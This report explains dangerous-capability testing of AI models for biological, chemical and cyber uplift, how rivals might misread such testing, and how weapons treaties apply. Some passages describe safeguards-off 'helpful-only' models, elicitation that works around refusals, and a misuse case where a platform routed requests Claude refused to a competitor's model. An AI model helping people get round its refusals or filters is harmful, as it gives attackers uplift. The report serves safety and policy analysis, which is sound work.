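# How AI laboratories can show that their dangerous-capability tests are defensive

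## What do AI laboratories test for, and what does the testing produce?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause large-scale harm, for example with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. AI laboratories, or labs, are the companies that build the most advanced models. They run these tests before they release a model and use the results to decide what protections it needs. Most of the tests concern large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

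Testers have to ask a model for the kind of help an attacker would want in order to find out how much it could provide. They write exam questions about viruses, ask volunteers to plan imaginary attacks, and have models try to break into practice computers. A weapons programme would do some of the same things if it wanted to know how useful AI could be. A laboratory may therefore know that its purpose is defensive and still have trouble showing this to anyone who does not already trust it, especially a rival government.

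### Thresholds, uplift and elicitation

The companies test because their own safety frameworks require it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have each published a framework that sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the model's test results at release, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type of weapon.

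Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model but not a CB-2 model. For CB-1 models, it filters conversations in real time, limits who can be exempted from the filters, pays outsiders who find ways around them, and secures the model against theft. OpenAI's framework also sets thresholds for cybersecurity capability, and in September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level.

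A company can treat a model as over a threshold without showing that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. This rule is sensible for safety, but it also means that companies publish statements about weapons capability that they are not fully sure of, and readers abroad may not notice the uncertainty.

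Most of the biological and chemical thresholds refer to uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task, or a stand-in for it, with the model than without it. The comparison matters because an attacker without AI still has a search engine. Measuring uplift well also requires elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a fairly typical process. For each subject, the team tried a range of standing instructions to the model and reported the best score. In hacking tests, it gave the model ten attempts at every challenge and counted a single success as a pass, since a real attacker can also try again. It did not retrain the model to be more harmful because it assumed the attacker is not an expert in language models, but it plans to explore such retraining later.

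Refusals make elicitation harder. Companies train their commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add a filter. Such a model may do badly on a virology exam because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to answer. Meta found a less obvious form of this problem in a model it used for comparison, which sometimes gave general advice on a hacking challenge without taking the steps to solve it. The testers called these responses "soft refusals" and thought they might help explain why the model solved none of the hard challenges.

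Refusals can lower a model's test scores, so testers use safeguards-off models, which are versions that do not refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic used its version, which it calls "helpful-only", wherever refusals would have had this effect, although even this version occasionally refused. Companies also need to know in advance what someone could do with the underlying model after tricking the filters, or stealing the model and removing them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable, which anyone can use, and Mythos, which organisations must apply for, as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

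### Kinds of test, from least to most realistic

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. One of the harder sets, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers problems that come up in laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1. A low score on such a test is reassuring, but Ho and Berg argue that a high score is hard to interpret because answering questions leaves out most of what makes the real work difficult.

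In agent tasks, the model has tools and must complete a job that takes many steps. Meta tested its Code World Model, a fairly small model for writing software, on 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, and it solved ten. It did not take full control of any machine in a separate set of ten practice machines. Anthropic uses two long virology exercises as agent tasks and counts a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87.

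Human uplift trials compare people who work with the model to a control group who work without it. In one trial, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and contained far fewer critical failures.

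A larger Amazon study had more mixed results. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited people with a little relevant education to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some could use the model from the start, some never could, and some planned without it on one day and revised with it on the next. This let the researchers measure the model's help in writing a plan separately from its help in improving one. Graders did not know which group a plan came from. They rated the instructions in some model-assisted plans as expert-level, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks.

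The effect of model assistance is smaller in laboratory studies, which come closest to real conditions. The largest, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading models without the usual safety filters. In the model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within chance. The model group did progress further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

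*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) instead covered eight sets of tasks done on a computer, and novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review the evidence in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and conclude that uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks. That seems right for the models in these trials, but companies have since released much stronger ones, so the laboratory result in particular may already be out of date.

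### Two recent tests

In December 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory best known for designing nuclear weapons, published a small pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). They wanted to measure "real uplift", their term for a gain in what an untrained person can do at the bench, rather than describe. They recruited ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. The task, a common one in research, was to make harmless laboratory bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body converts into insulin.

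The work took about three days, and each day's stage depended on the one before. Four of the five people in the control group completed the first day, as did all five with ChatGPT. Most failures came on the second day, which only one of the remaining four in the control group completed, compared with three of the five with ChatGPT. Everyone who reached the third day finished. After a second attempt, three of the five people without ChatGPT had finished, and four of the five with it.

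These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. If ChatGPT had made no difference, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap that large in its favour about one time in four. The researchers also had an expert help volunteers who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study could not reach statistical significance, and they recommend that future studies concentrate on how uplift happens. Their early trials show why that could be useful. A version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

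Anthropic's chemical and biological tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, focused more on whether the model could help experts than on whether it could help novices, because the company already treats its models as able to help novices. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence worked with a mostly helpful-only version to develop catastrophic scenarios, then scored the model's contribution from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (insight that few experts in the world could offer). The median score in biology was 2. In chemistry, two experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0, which suggests that such ratings depend on the rater. The experts judged the scenarios largely feasible. In a separate exercise, Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a new or enhanced agent capable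 of mass harm, and their plans were rated only marginally feasible.

Anthropic also ran a version with a protective task, in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included experts on plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell them from the others, and the best non-expert team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but this is only their opinion, since Anthropic describes no team that tried it unaided.

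From all this, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas and poor judgement. How far short it falls is less clear. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, went through similar exercises in the autumn. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the newer model had not crossed the threshold but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have counted as crossing it. This also makes it hard for outsiders to check the company's reasoning.

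### What the tests leave behind

Anything that a test leaves behind is an evaluation artifact. The main kinds are:

- safeguards-off models, such as Anthropic's helpful-only versions;
- question sets, with their answers and marking schemes, some of them private because they deal with work that leads directly to harmful agents;
- transcripts of what people asked and what the model answered (Hong and colleagues kept chat logs and search histories from all 39 sessions of their trial);
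- written attack plans, which Amazon's participants produced for all four types of weapon, always with at least 100 casualties as the aim;
- trial results, including expert ratings of which plans would work and where they would fail;
- laboratory material, such as the altered bacteria at Los Alamos;
- working exploits, meaning programs that take advantage of a flaw in software to break into it.

The products of this testing vary greatly in sensitivity. The bacteria from Los Alamos are harmless, while a graded collection of attack plans could help an attacker. A model without safeguards is useful for both ordinary research and weapons work, and no one can tell from the file which use its owner intends.

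### The same test from two sides

In the Los Alamos study, ten volunteers made a precursor of insulin in ordinary bacteria. A review board for research on human subjects approved the design beforehand. The researchers chose a task in which, in their view, no likely mistake could create a hazard. They watched the volunteers work and published their methods along with the weaknesses. They say they wanted to find where controls on AI might stop misuse without hindering good science. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the purpose in much the same way.

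Suppose an intelligence analyst in a rival country has to write a report on the study from fragments. The analyst knows that OpenAI announced a partnership on "bioscience capabilities" with a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. One of the paper's authors works in that laboratory's National Security and Defense Program Office. Romero-Severson and colleagues called the task "a reasonable proxy for procedures that could be useful to a malicious actor", and the staff who had AI did better at it.

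The analyst reads other companies' documents too. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* adds that the raw capabilities of leading models could speed up states' weapons programmes. Anthropic offers this as a reason to restrict access, but the analyst may reasonably ask who already has it. The analyst also cannot see whether a second, secret study used a more dangerous task. A memo warning that the United States is learning how to train weapons staff with AI could therefore reach the wrong conclusion even if every fact in it were true.

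The charge would also be serious, because the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons.

Laboratories have to reassure several audiences with different needs. The public mostly wants to know that a product on sale will not help someone attack them, and that the testing itself is safe. The home government can ask for more than a published summary. Anthropic, for example, has let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. Allies may get similar access, as the UK AI Security Institute has with Anthropic. Rival states have no such access, and they may suspect that the home government is the customer for the capability being tested. A private briefing in Washington can reassure US officials without reassuring officials in Beijing, who may even see it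 as further evidence that the company works for the state.

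## Why might a rival misread defensive testing, and what makes a reassurance believable?

The analyst in the rival capital faces what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. They have studied it for decades, mostly in relation to warships and missiles. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted it with ordinary life, where people can bar their windows without alarming anyone but criminals. States often can't protect themselves without alarming other states. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also threaten German colonies and trade, so Germany had reason to worry whatever Britain intended.

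### When defence looks like attack

The security dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, because each side can then feel safe with modest forces. It almost disappears when observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, a property political scientists call distinguishability. For example, a country that relies on fixed forts and a small army to man them is clearly not preparing to invade. Jervis calls the situation "doubly dangerous" when attack has the advantage and both kinds of preparation look the same. Even a peaceful state then has to arm itself as an aggressor would.

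Jervis accepted that few weapons are purely defensive. Even anti-aircraft missiles, which seem defensive because they have to wait for the enemy to arrive, can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield. Some diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars concluded that a weapon could be judged only by its owner's intentions. Jervis thought this went too far, because many cases are clear even if no rule settles all of them.

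The example in Jervis's article closest to AI testing concerns submarines. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are hard to find, so they can survive an attack and strike back. Jervis pointed out that if a state tried to look peaceful by not developing ways to hunt the other side's submarines, it would not know whether its own were safe. It would have to study submarine-hunting to learn what the other side might be able to do and to design defences. AI laboratories test for dangerous capabilities for much the same reason.

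Biological testing probably belongs in or near the doubly dangerous category. The defender's experiments look like the attacker's, and defences against biological attack are generally weak, as Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), an essay collection from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. The comparison with submarines is limited, though, because a test result is several steps away from a usable weapon. A worried government therefore has more time to check its suspicions than if a rival were deploying missiles.

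### What Anthropic could not tell about its own users

Laboratories face the same difficulty when they observe others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. The company withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

In the first case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity, which might help in designing vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and hid their locations. Its developer had built a way to use a competitor's model for requests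 that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

The other cases were no easier to interpret:

- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The results could help scientists recognise a natural pandemic strain early, or help someone create one.
- A customer of an account reseller had Claude draft, in about an hour, a grant application on the genes that poxviruses use to disable immune defences. The stated aim was to weaken the virus.
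- A researcher compiled an atlas of molecules from animal venoms in order to find painkillers and antidepressants. Some of the molecules act on targets involved in paralysis.
- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme, mostly with medical aims, and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic wrote of these scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It concluded that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical areas. In the two toxin cases, the company banned the accounts for evading its geographic restrictions. It could establish this violation without deciding what the research was for.

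Outside experts read the cases differently. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who saw the findings before their release, called them "chilling examples" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said in an interview for Gounder (2026), *Anthropic report*, that no one could tell from the cases whether the research was linked to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know what the researchers had published, who funded them, what their institutions did, and whether other evidence pointed to an active programme. Hiding one's location may be a sign of secret weapons work, but scientists in blocked countries may also do it to get the best tools for their careers.

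The evidence seems to fit Koblentz's reading better. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic reached this uncertain verdict despite having unusually good information. In the bird flu case it had thousands of messages between the researcher and Claude, far more than a foreign intelligence service is likely to have about a laboratory's tests. The foreign service could also apply Anthropic's warning signs to American companies. Military connections, state support and deliberately vague descriptions of biological agents made Anthropic suspicious. American AI companies work with a nuclear weapons laboratory, brief their government and keep some of their biology questions private. They have good reasons for this, as the scientists in Anthropic's cases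 may have had for their own conduct.

### Could AI rivalry change how China sees US biology?

Nathan Paxton, who directs global biological policy at NTI, thinks the wider contest over AI could make a rival more likely to misread defensive testing. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on 24 September 2026, he observes that prominent Americans, including Senator Ted Cruz and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, want the United States to keep its lead in AI and exclude China from the gains. Leading voices also put the chance that AI will end humanity at 10 to 25 percent. China may see its exclusion from such a technology as a threat, whatever reassurances the United States offers.

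Paxton uses Jervis's work on misperception to extend the argument to biology. Leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival's actions, and suspicion in one area spreads to others. Paxton therefore argues that if the United States pursues AI superiority without safeguards that China can recognise as adequate, China might revise its view of whether the United States wants biological weapons.

A careful analyst should not infer much about biological weapons from US talk of AI superiority alone. A US government would want to lead in AI whether or not it wanted such weapons, and Paxton notes that they are slow and unpredictable compared with the alternatives. The talk would mislead rival officials only if they reasoned less carefully than this or became more suspicious of later evidence, which is quite possible. Jervis observed that states underestimate how threatening they look to others, so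 US officials might not notice the problem until it was serious.

The history of biological weapons gives some support to the worry. A review of the public evidence cited by NTI found that 44 countries had been suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a programme at some point and three only considered one. The other 18 probably never had one, so about two in five suspicions were probably wrong.

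The clearest direct evidence about AI testing would be a government publicly accusing a laboratory of using its evaluations as cover for weapons work, much as Russia has accused the United States over biological laboratories in Ukraine. *美媒：美国担忧ChatGPT提供生物武器制造指导* (2026), an article for Chinese readers from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays a Wall Street Journal story that the White House and the Pentagon fear ChatGPT could teach its users to make biological weapons. It adds that OpenAI banned users who asked for such help but did not report them to the police. The article attributes the danger to careless companies and malicious users, and does not mention evaluations.

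A single article is weak evidence, because Russian or Chinese officials may have accused a laboratory elsewhere, and officials may suspect something for years without saying so publicly. For now, Paxton's argument is best treated as a plausible forecast.

### What makes a reassurance believable

A laboratory can respond to suspicion by saying that its tests are defensive, but the managers of a weapons programme would say the same. The people saying it may even be sincere and wrong. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers and ultimately aimed to produce biological weapons. Most of its researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

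A costly signal is more persuasive. This is an act that would be much harder or more expensive for an actor with hostile aims than for one without them. That difference matters more than the total expense or difficulty. For instance, an honest laboratory could spend $100 million on vaccine research, but so could one secretly helping to design weapons, and it might find the research useful. Unannounced visits by outsiders would take some of an honest laboratory's time and reduce its confidentiality, but they might expose a dishonest one.

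Jervis suggested that the United States could send a signal of this kind by giving up some of its ability to fight Soviet submarines in a long conventional war, a kind of war he thought unlikely. The Soviet Union would then have less reason to fear for the submarines that carried its nuclear missiles.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of signal can matter. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a foreign testing programme is offensive. Out of 1,000 such programmes, the observer would then expect 100 to be offensive and 900 defensive. Suppose also that:

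- 95% of defensive programmes and 90% of offensive ones would issue a statement of peaceful purpose;
- 80% of defensive programmes and 20% of offensive ones would accept an inspection;
- investigators would find a hidden project in 5% of defensive programmes and 50% of offensive ones.

The observer can now count how many programmes of each type fit a given piece of evidence. Each row of the table starts again from 10%.

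| What the observer learns | Defensive programmes that fit | Offensive programmes that fit | Chance that this one is offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| It issued a statement | 855 | 90 | 9.5% |
| It accepted an inspection | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| It refused an inspection | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| It had a hidden project | 45 | 50 | 53% |

A statement that testing is defensive barely changes a rival's estimate, because nearly every programme would issue one. Accepting an inspection is much more informative if defensive programmes are more likely to do it. Suppose a rival puts the odds that a programme is offensive at 1 to 9, or 10%, and a defensive programme is four times as likely as an offensive one to accept an inspection. If the programme accepts, the odds that it is offensive fall to 1 to 36, or about 2.7%.

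These results depend on how likely the observer thinks an offensive programme is to accept an inspection, and on how suspicious the observer is to begin with. If the observer thinks 70% of offensive programmes would accept one because they could stage it, acceptance lowers the estimated chance that the programme is offensive only to 8.9%. Someone who began at 50% would still be at 20% after the original inspection, twice the first observer's starting estimate. If Paxton is right about rivalry over AI, Chinese officials may start from a higher figure than American ones would expect.

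Discovering a hidden project changes an observer's estimate the most. Even if the inspection had lowered it to 2.7%, the discovery would raise it to about 22%. Yet nearly half of the programmes with hidden projects in this example are defensive. Honest organisations keep secrets for many reasons, including security, commercial advantage and embarrassment, but someone who uncovers a secret cannot see the reason for it. The United States faced this problem in 2001, when journalists revealed secret US biodefence projects.

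A laboratory's partial account of its testing can do harm if readers take it for a complete one. The laboratory can avoid this without publishing everything if it says that it is withholding a group of tests, describes them in general terms and explains why it is withholding them. A later leak would then reveal details of tests that outsiders already knew about. Outsiders might still suspect the laboratory of lying about what the tests contain, but they would be less likely to mistake innocent secrecy for a sign of guilt.

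*Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that signals can be noisy and sometimes confuse part of their audience. It also points out that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and that their motives may differ from those of their home governments. Signals about submarines did not have this complication. A company can open its own test programme to inspection, but it cannot show what its government does with the same model in a classified facility. A rival that accepts the company is honest may therefore still worry about its government.

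### How openness can expose secrets

Inspection is much more convincing than a statement, yet states accept it less often than this would suggest. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating cannot explain their reluctance, because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side look. The obstacle is that inspectors may learn more than they came to check. A visit to confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating without endangering the inspected state, and sometimes no agreement can do both.

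Coe and Vaynman set this out in a mathematical model. One state promises not to arm, and the other rewards it for keeping the promise. In each period the first state can cheat by trying to arm in secret, at a cost k. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, in which case everyone finds out. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. Without inspections, an agreement can hold only if:

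δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the value both states save by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is the most the other state could offer as a reward. G is what the cheat would gain from being newly armed, compared with being caught and punished. The factor δ is a little below 1 because future gains count for less than present ones. The left side is the reward the cheat risks losing, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, less its cost.

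Inspections make cheating less attractive by making detection more likely. But in the model, they can also weaken the inspected state in a future conflict. If they weaken it enough, the inspecting state does better by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it has learned. Under some conditions, no degree of openness will make an agreement work.

According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War even though it had no weapons programme to hide, because it believed the United States would use the information to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments could not be sure that Iraq had no programme, and their doubts contributed to the 2003 war. Iraq resembled the 180 defensive programmes in the table that refuse inspection. Most programmes that refuse are innocent, but an observer is still right to become more suspicious of them.

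This trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They asked how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which they call integration. Inspectors need to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals more about other military and economic activities when the technology is highly integrated.

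Civilian nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from military nuclear technology, but it is not widely integrated with a country's other military systems. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, but inspecting it reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft. States have therefore accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

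Vaynman and Volpe find that agreements almost always fail when a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely integrated, a combination they call the "dead zone." Cyber weapons and modern biotechnology both fall into it. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only exception among the dead-zone technologies they studied, and they consider it flawed because of its serious verification problems. They expect military AI to end up in the dead zone too. Any sign of an AI system's purpose would be hidden in its internal workings, which governments would be reluctant to show a rival for fear of exposing other military or commercial secrets.

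Dangerous-capability evaluations are hard to inspect without exposing company secrets. They combine AI with biology or hacking, and the safeguards-off model that a company tests is usually a version of the product it sells. Inspectors checking what the company had asked the model about viruses could therefore learn about its most valuable asset. AI also adds a risk that naval inspections did not have, because an inspector who obtained a copy of the model could use it.

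Vaynman and Volpe's forecast is about limits on military AI, however, and an outsider asking whether a particular test is defensive has a narrower question. They suggest that governments dealing with dead-zone technologies focus on what others do rather than what others possess, but a government that does this may learn of a violation only after the damage is done.

How easily a rival can tell peaceful activity from military activity can also change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because each used similar rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites above ground. The United States dropped its demand for inspections,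 and the two governments agreed on limits. A laboratory can choose where to keep a model whose safeguards are off, who may use it and for what. It cannot make the model file itself look peaceful, but it can keep records of those choices that an outsider could check.

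## Does testing a model for weapons capability break the weapons treaties?

Testing a model on a computer for a protective purpose almost certainly breaks neither the biological nor the chemical weapons treaty. Whether the treaties ban something depends mostly on its holder's purpose, so an AI laboratory's records of why it keeps a model and who may use it could also matter in law. Compliance is less certain when testers make something in a physical laboratory, and some national laws are stricter than the treaties.

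### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

Article I of the BWC has two parts. The first bars member states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify their type and quantity. (Prophylactic work prevents disease, as vaccines do.) Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion because whether an agent is allowed depends on the purpose for holding it, not on a fixed list.

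For example, doctors inject tiny amounts of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, to treat muscle disorders. A clinic may lawfully keep a few vials but not a tonne, whatever its managers say about their plans, because no clinic needs that much. Outsiders can therefore check a stated purpose against the type and quantity of the substance held.

Because the treaty has no list of agents, it also covers those that nobody had imagined in 1972, when states first signed it. Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* that Article I applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes those made from synthetic DNA. In 2011 the members also agreed that Article I applies to developments in every field of science relevant to the treaty. The treaty would also cover an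 agent designed with an AI model.

The second part of Article I bans weapons, equipment and delivery devices "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" or in war. It contains no exception for protective work, so some international lawyers conclude that a state may not build such a device even to study it. *Biological Threat Assessment*, Tucker's 2004 critique of US policy, gives their argument that if defensive intent were an excuse, a state could collect every component of a weapon under cover of research, and nobody could judge whether it was complying. The US government, however, defended its rebuilding of a Soviet bomblet by arguing that the defensive intent made the work lawful.

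"Hostile purposes" could refer to what a device is designed to do or to what its current owner intends. A replica built for study has a hostile purpose only in the first sense.

### What governments must do about companies

The BWC binds states, so a private company cannot break it. Article I applies directly to Los Alamos's studies because the US government owns the laboratory. For companies, the main provision is Article IV, which requires each member to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have effective laws against private groups making or acquiring biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

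Article III bars members from transferring banned items to anyone. Members also promise that they will not help or encourage other governments or international bodies "in any way" to make or acquire them. This promise does not cover help to terrorists, whom governments have to deal with under Article IV and their own criminal law.

The main US provision is Section 175 of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code. Anyone who knowingly develops or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or knowingly assists a foreign state or an organisation to do so, can go to prison for life. A lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system of a type or in a quantity that no protective, "bona fide research" or other peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Section 175 applies these exemptions to delivery systems as well as to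 agents, so it is closer to the US government's reading of Article I than to the critics' reading.

Smallpox is an exception. Under Section 175c, making or possessing the virus for any purpose is a crime unless the Secretary of Health and Human Services has authorised the work. The minimum sentence is 25 years.

### How the chemical treaty differs

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, also defines weapons by purpose but spells out the exceptions. Under Article II, as published by the treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. In *Fundamental Provisions*, India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC) explains that the condition on type and quantity protects against abuse of the exception for permitted purposes.

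The CWC's permitted purposes include industry, research, medicine and work "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals" and chemical weapons. The treaty covers only equipment specifically designed for use directly with chemical munitions, a narrower rule than the BWC's. It also goes further than the BWC on assistance, banning help to anyone, not only states, in doing what the treaty forbids.

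The CWC also requires each member to send the OPCW information every year on its national programmes for protection against chemical weapons. The aim, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Information Regarding National Programmes Related to Protective Purposes* (2004), is to make those programmes more transparent. But 35 of the 193 members submitted nothing between 1997 and June 2018 (OPCW, 2018).

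These declarations concern national programmes, so an AI company's chemistry tests would not obviously belong in them, but a government could choose to describe the tests there. The OPCW can also send inspectors to any member state (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*), while the BWC has no inspectorate.

### Does Article I cover information and software?

According to NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025), for decades few people contested the BWC's definition of a weapon, until synthetic biology and AI made it harder to separate peaceful from hostile work. AI testing is a clear example of this problem, because most of it produces only text.

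The argument that Article I does not cover such tests rests on the article's wording, which names agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery. A model's answer is none of these, and chatbots are not designed to spread disease. The list of banned activities also omits research, although the treaty does not define where research ends and development begins.

A proposal to add computer code to Article I supports this reading, since the addition would hardly be needed if the text already included code. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (Borkar, Kumar and Connors, 2025), a competition paper published by NTI, proposes adding "digital systems, computer code" to the second part of the article. Its main concern is hackers, who might, for example, alter an order at a DNA synthesis company so that its machines print DNA that encodes a toxin. Article I already covers the toxin, however it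 is produced, but does not mention the malicious code.

Even their wording would cover only code designed to serve hostile purposes. That would include a model trained to design pathogens for an army, but probably not a general model with its safeguards off. A model that testers train further on dangerous biology, to find the most it could do, is harder to classify because its design might be identical to that of the army's model.

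Opponents of the narrow reading can cite Article III. Its ban on assistance "in any way" has no obvious limit to physical objects, so a member could break the treaty by giving another state's weapons scientists a plan, or a model able to write one, without sending any microbes. Opponents can also argue that developing a weapon begins with designing it, so a state that asks a model for designs it intends to build has already begun development.

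Alexanian and colleagues offer some support for a broad reading. They note that the rules of treaty interpretation require states to read a treaty in light of its purpose, and the aim stated in the BWC's preamble is to "exclude completely the possibility" of biological agents being used as weapons. Broad terms can also take on new meanings as technology changes. But their argument concerns synthetic DNA, which is a physical material and can be part of an agent. Extending it to software would be a further step, which states have not clearly agreed to.

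The narrow reading of the treaties seems right for an honest test, and the broad reading seems right when a state uses the results to build a weapon, even though the test transcript could be the same in both cases.

### Four tests, from easiest to hardest

A multiple-choice exam on virology is the easiest case. It involves no agent or equipment, and setting it doesn't help any state acquire a weapon, so neither treaty is a serious obstacle. The only real dispute is about US export controls. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that these rules can cover unpublished information about making certain pathogens and toxins. Sharing covered information with a Canadian colleague in a Manhattan office counts as an export to Canada.

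US export controls exempt published information, so a laboratory that keeps its test questions private for safety may make them subject to those controls. The Commerce Department decides whether most exchanges of this information need a licence, and usually requires none for citizens of allied countries. The State Department controls information about militarised agents and is stricter. A licence from either department can take a month or more, while companies often want to finish testing within weeks. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation.

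If a model with its safeguards off writes a workable plan for growing and spreading a pathogen, the testers hold an attack plan but no agent. Article I probably does not cover the plan if they lock it away or delete it. But an American who knowingly gave it to a foreign weapons programme could face life in prison under Section 175, and Article III would apply if a government were responsible for the transfer.

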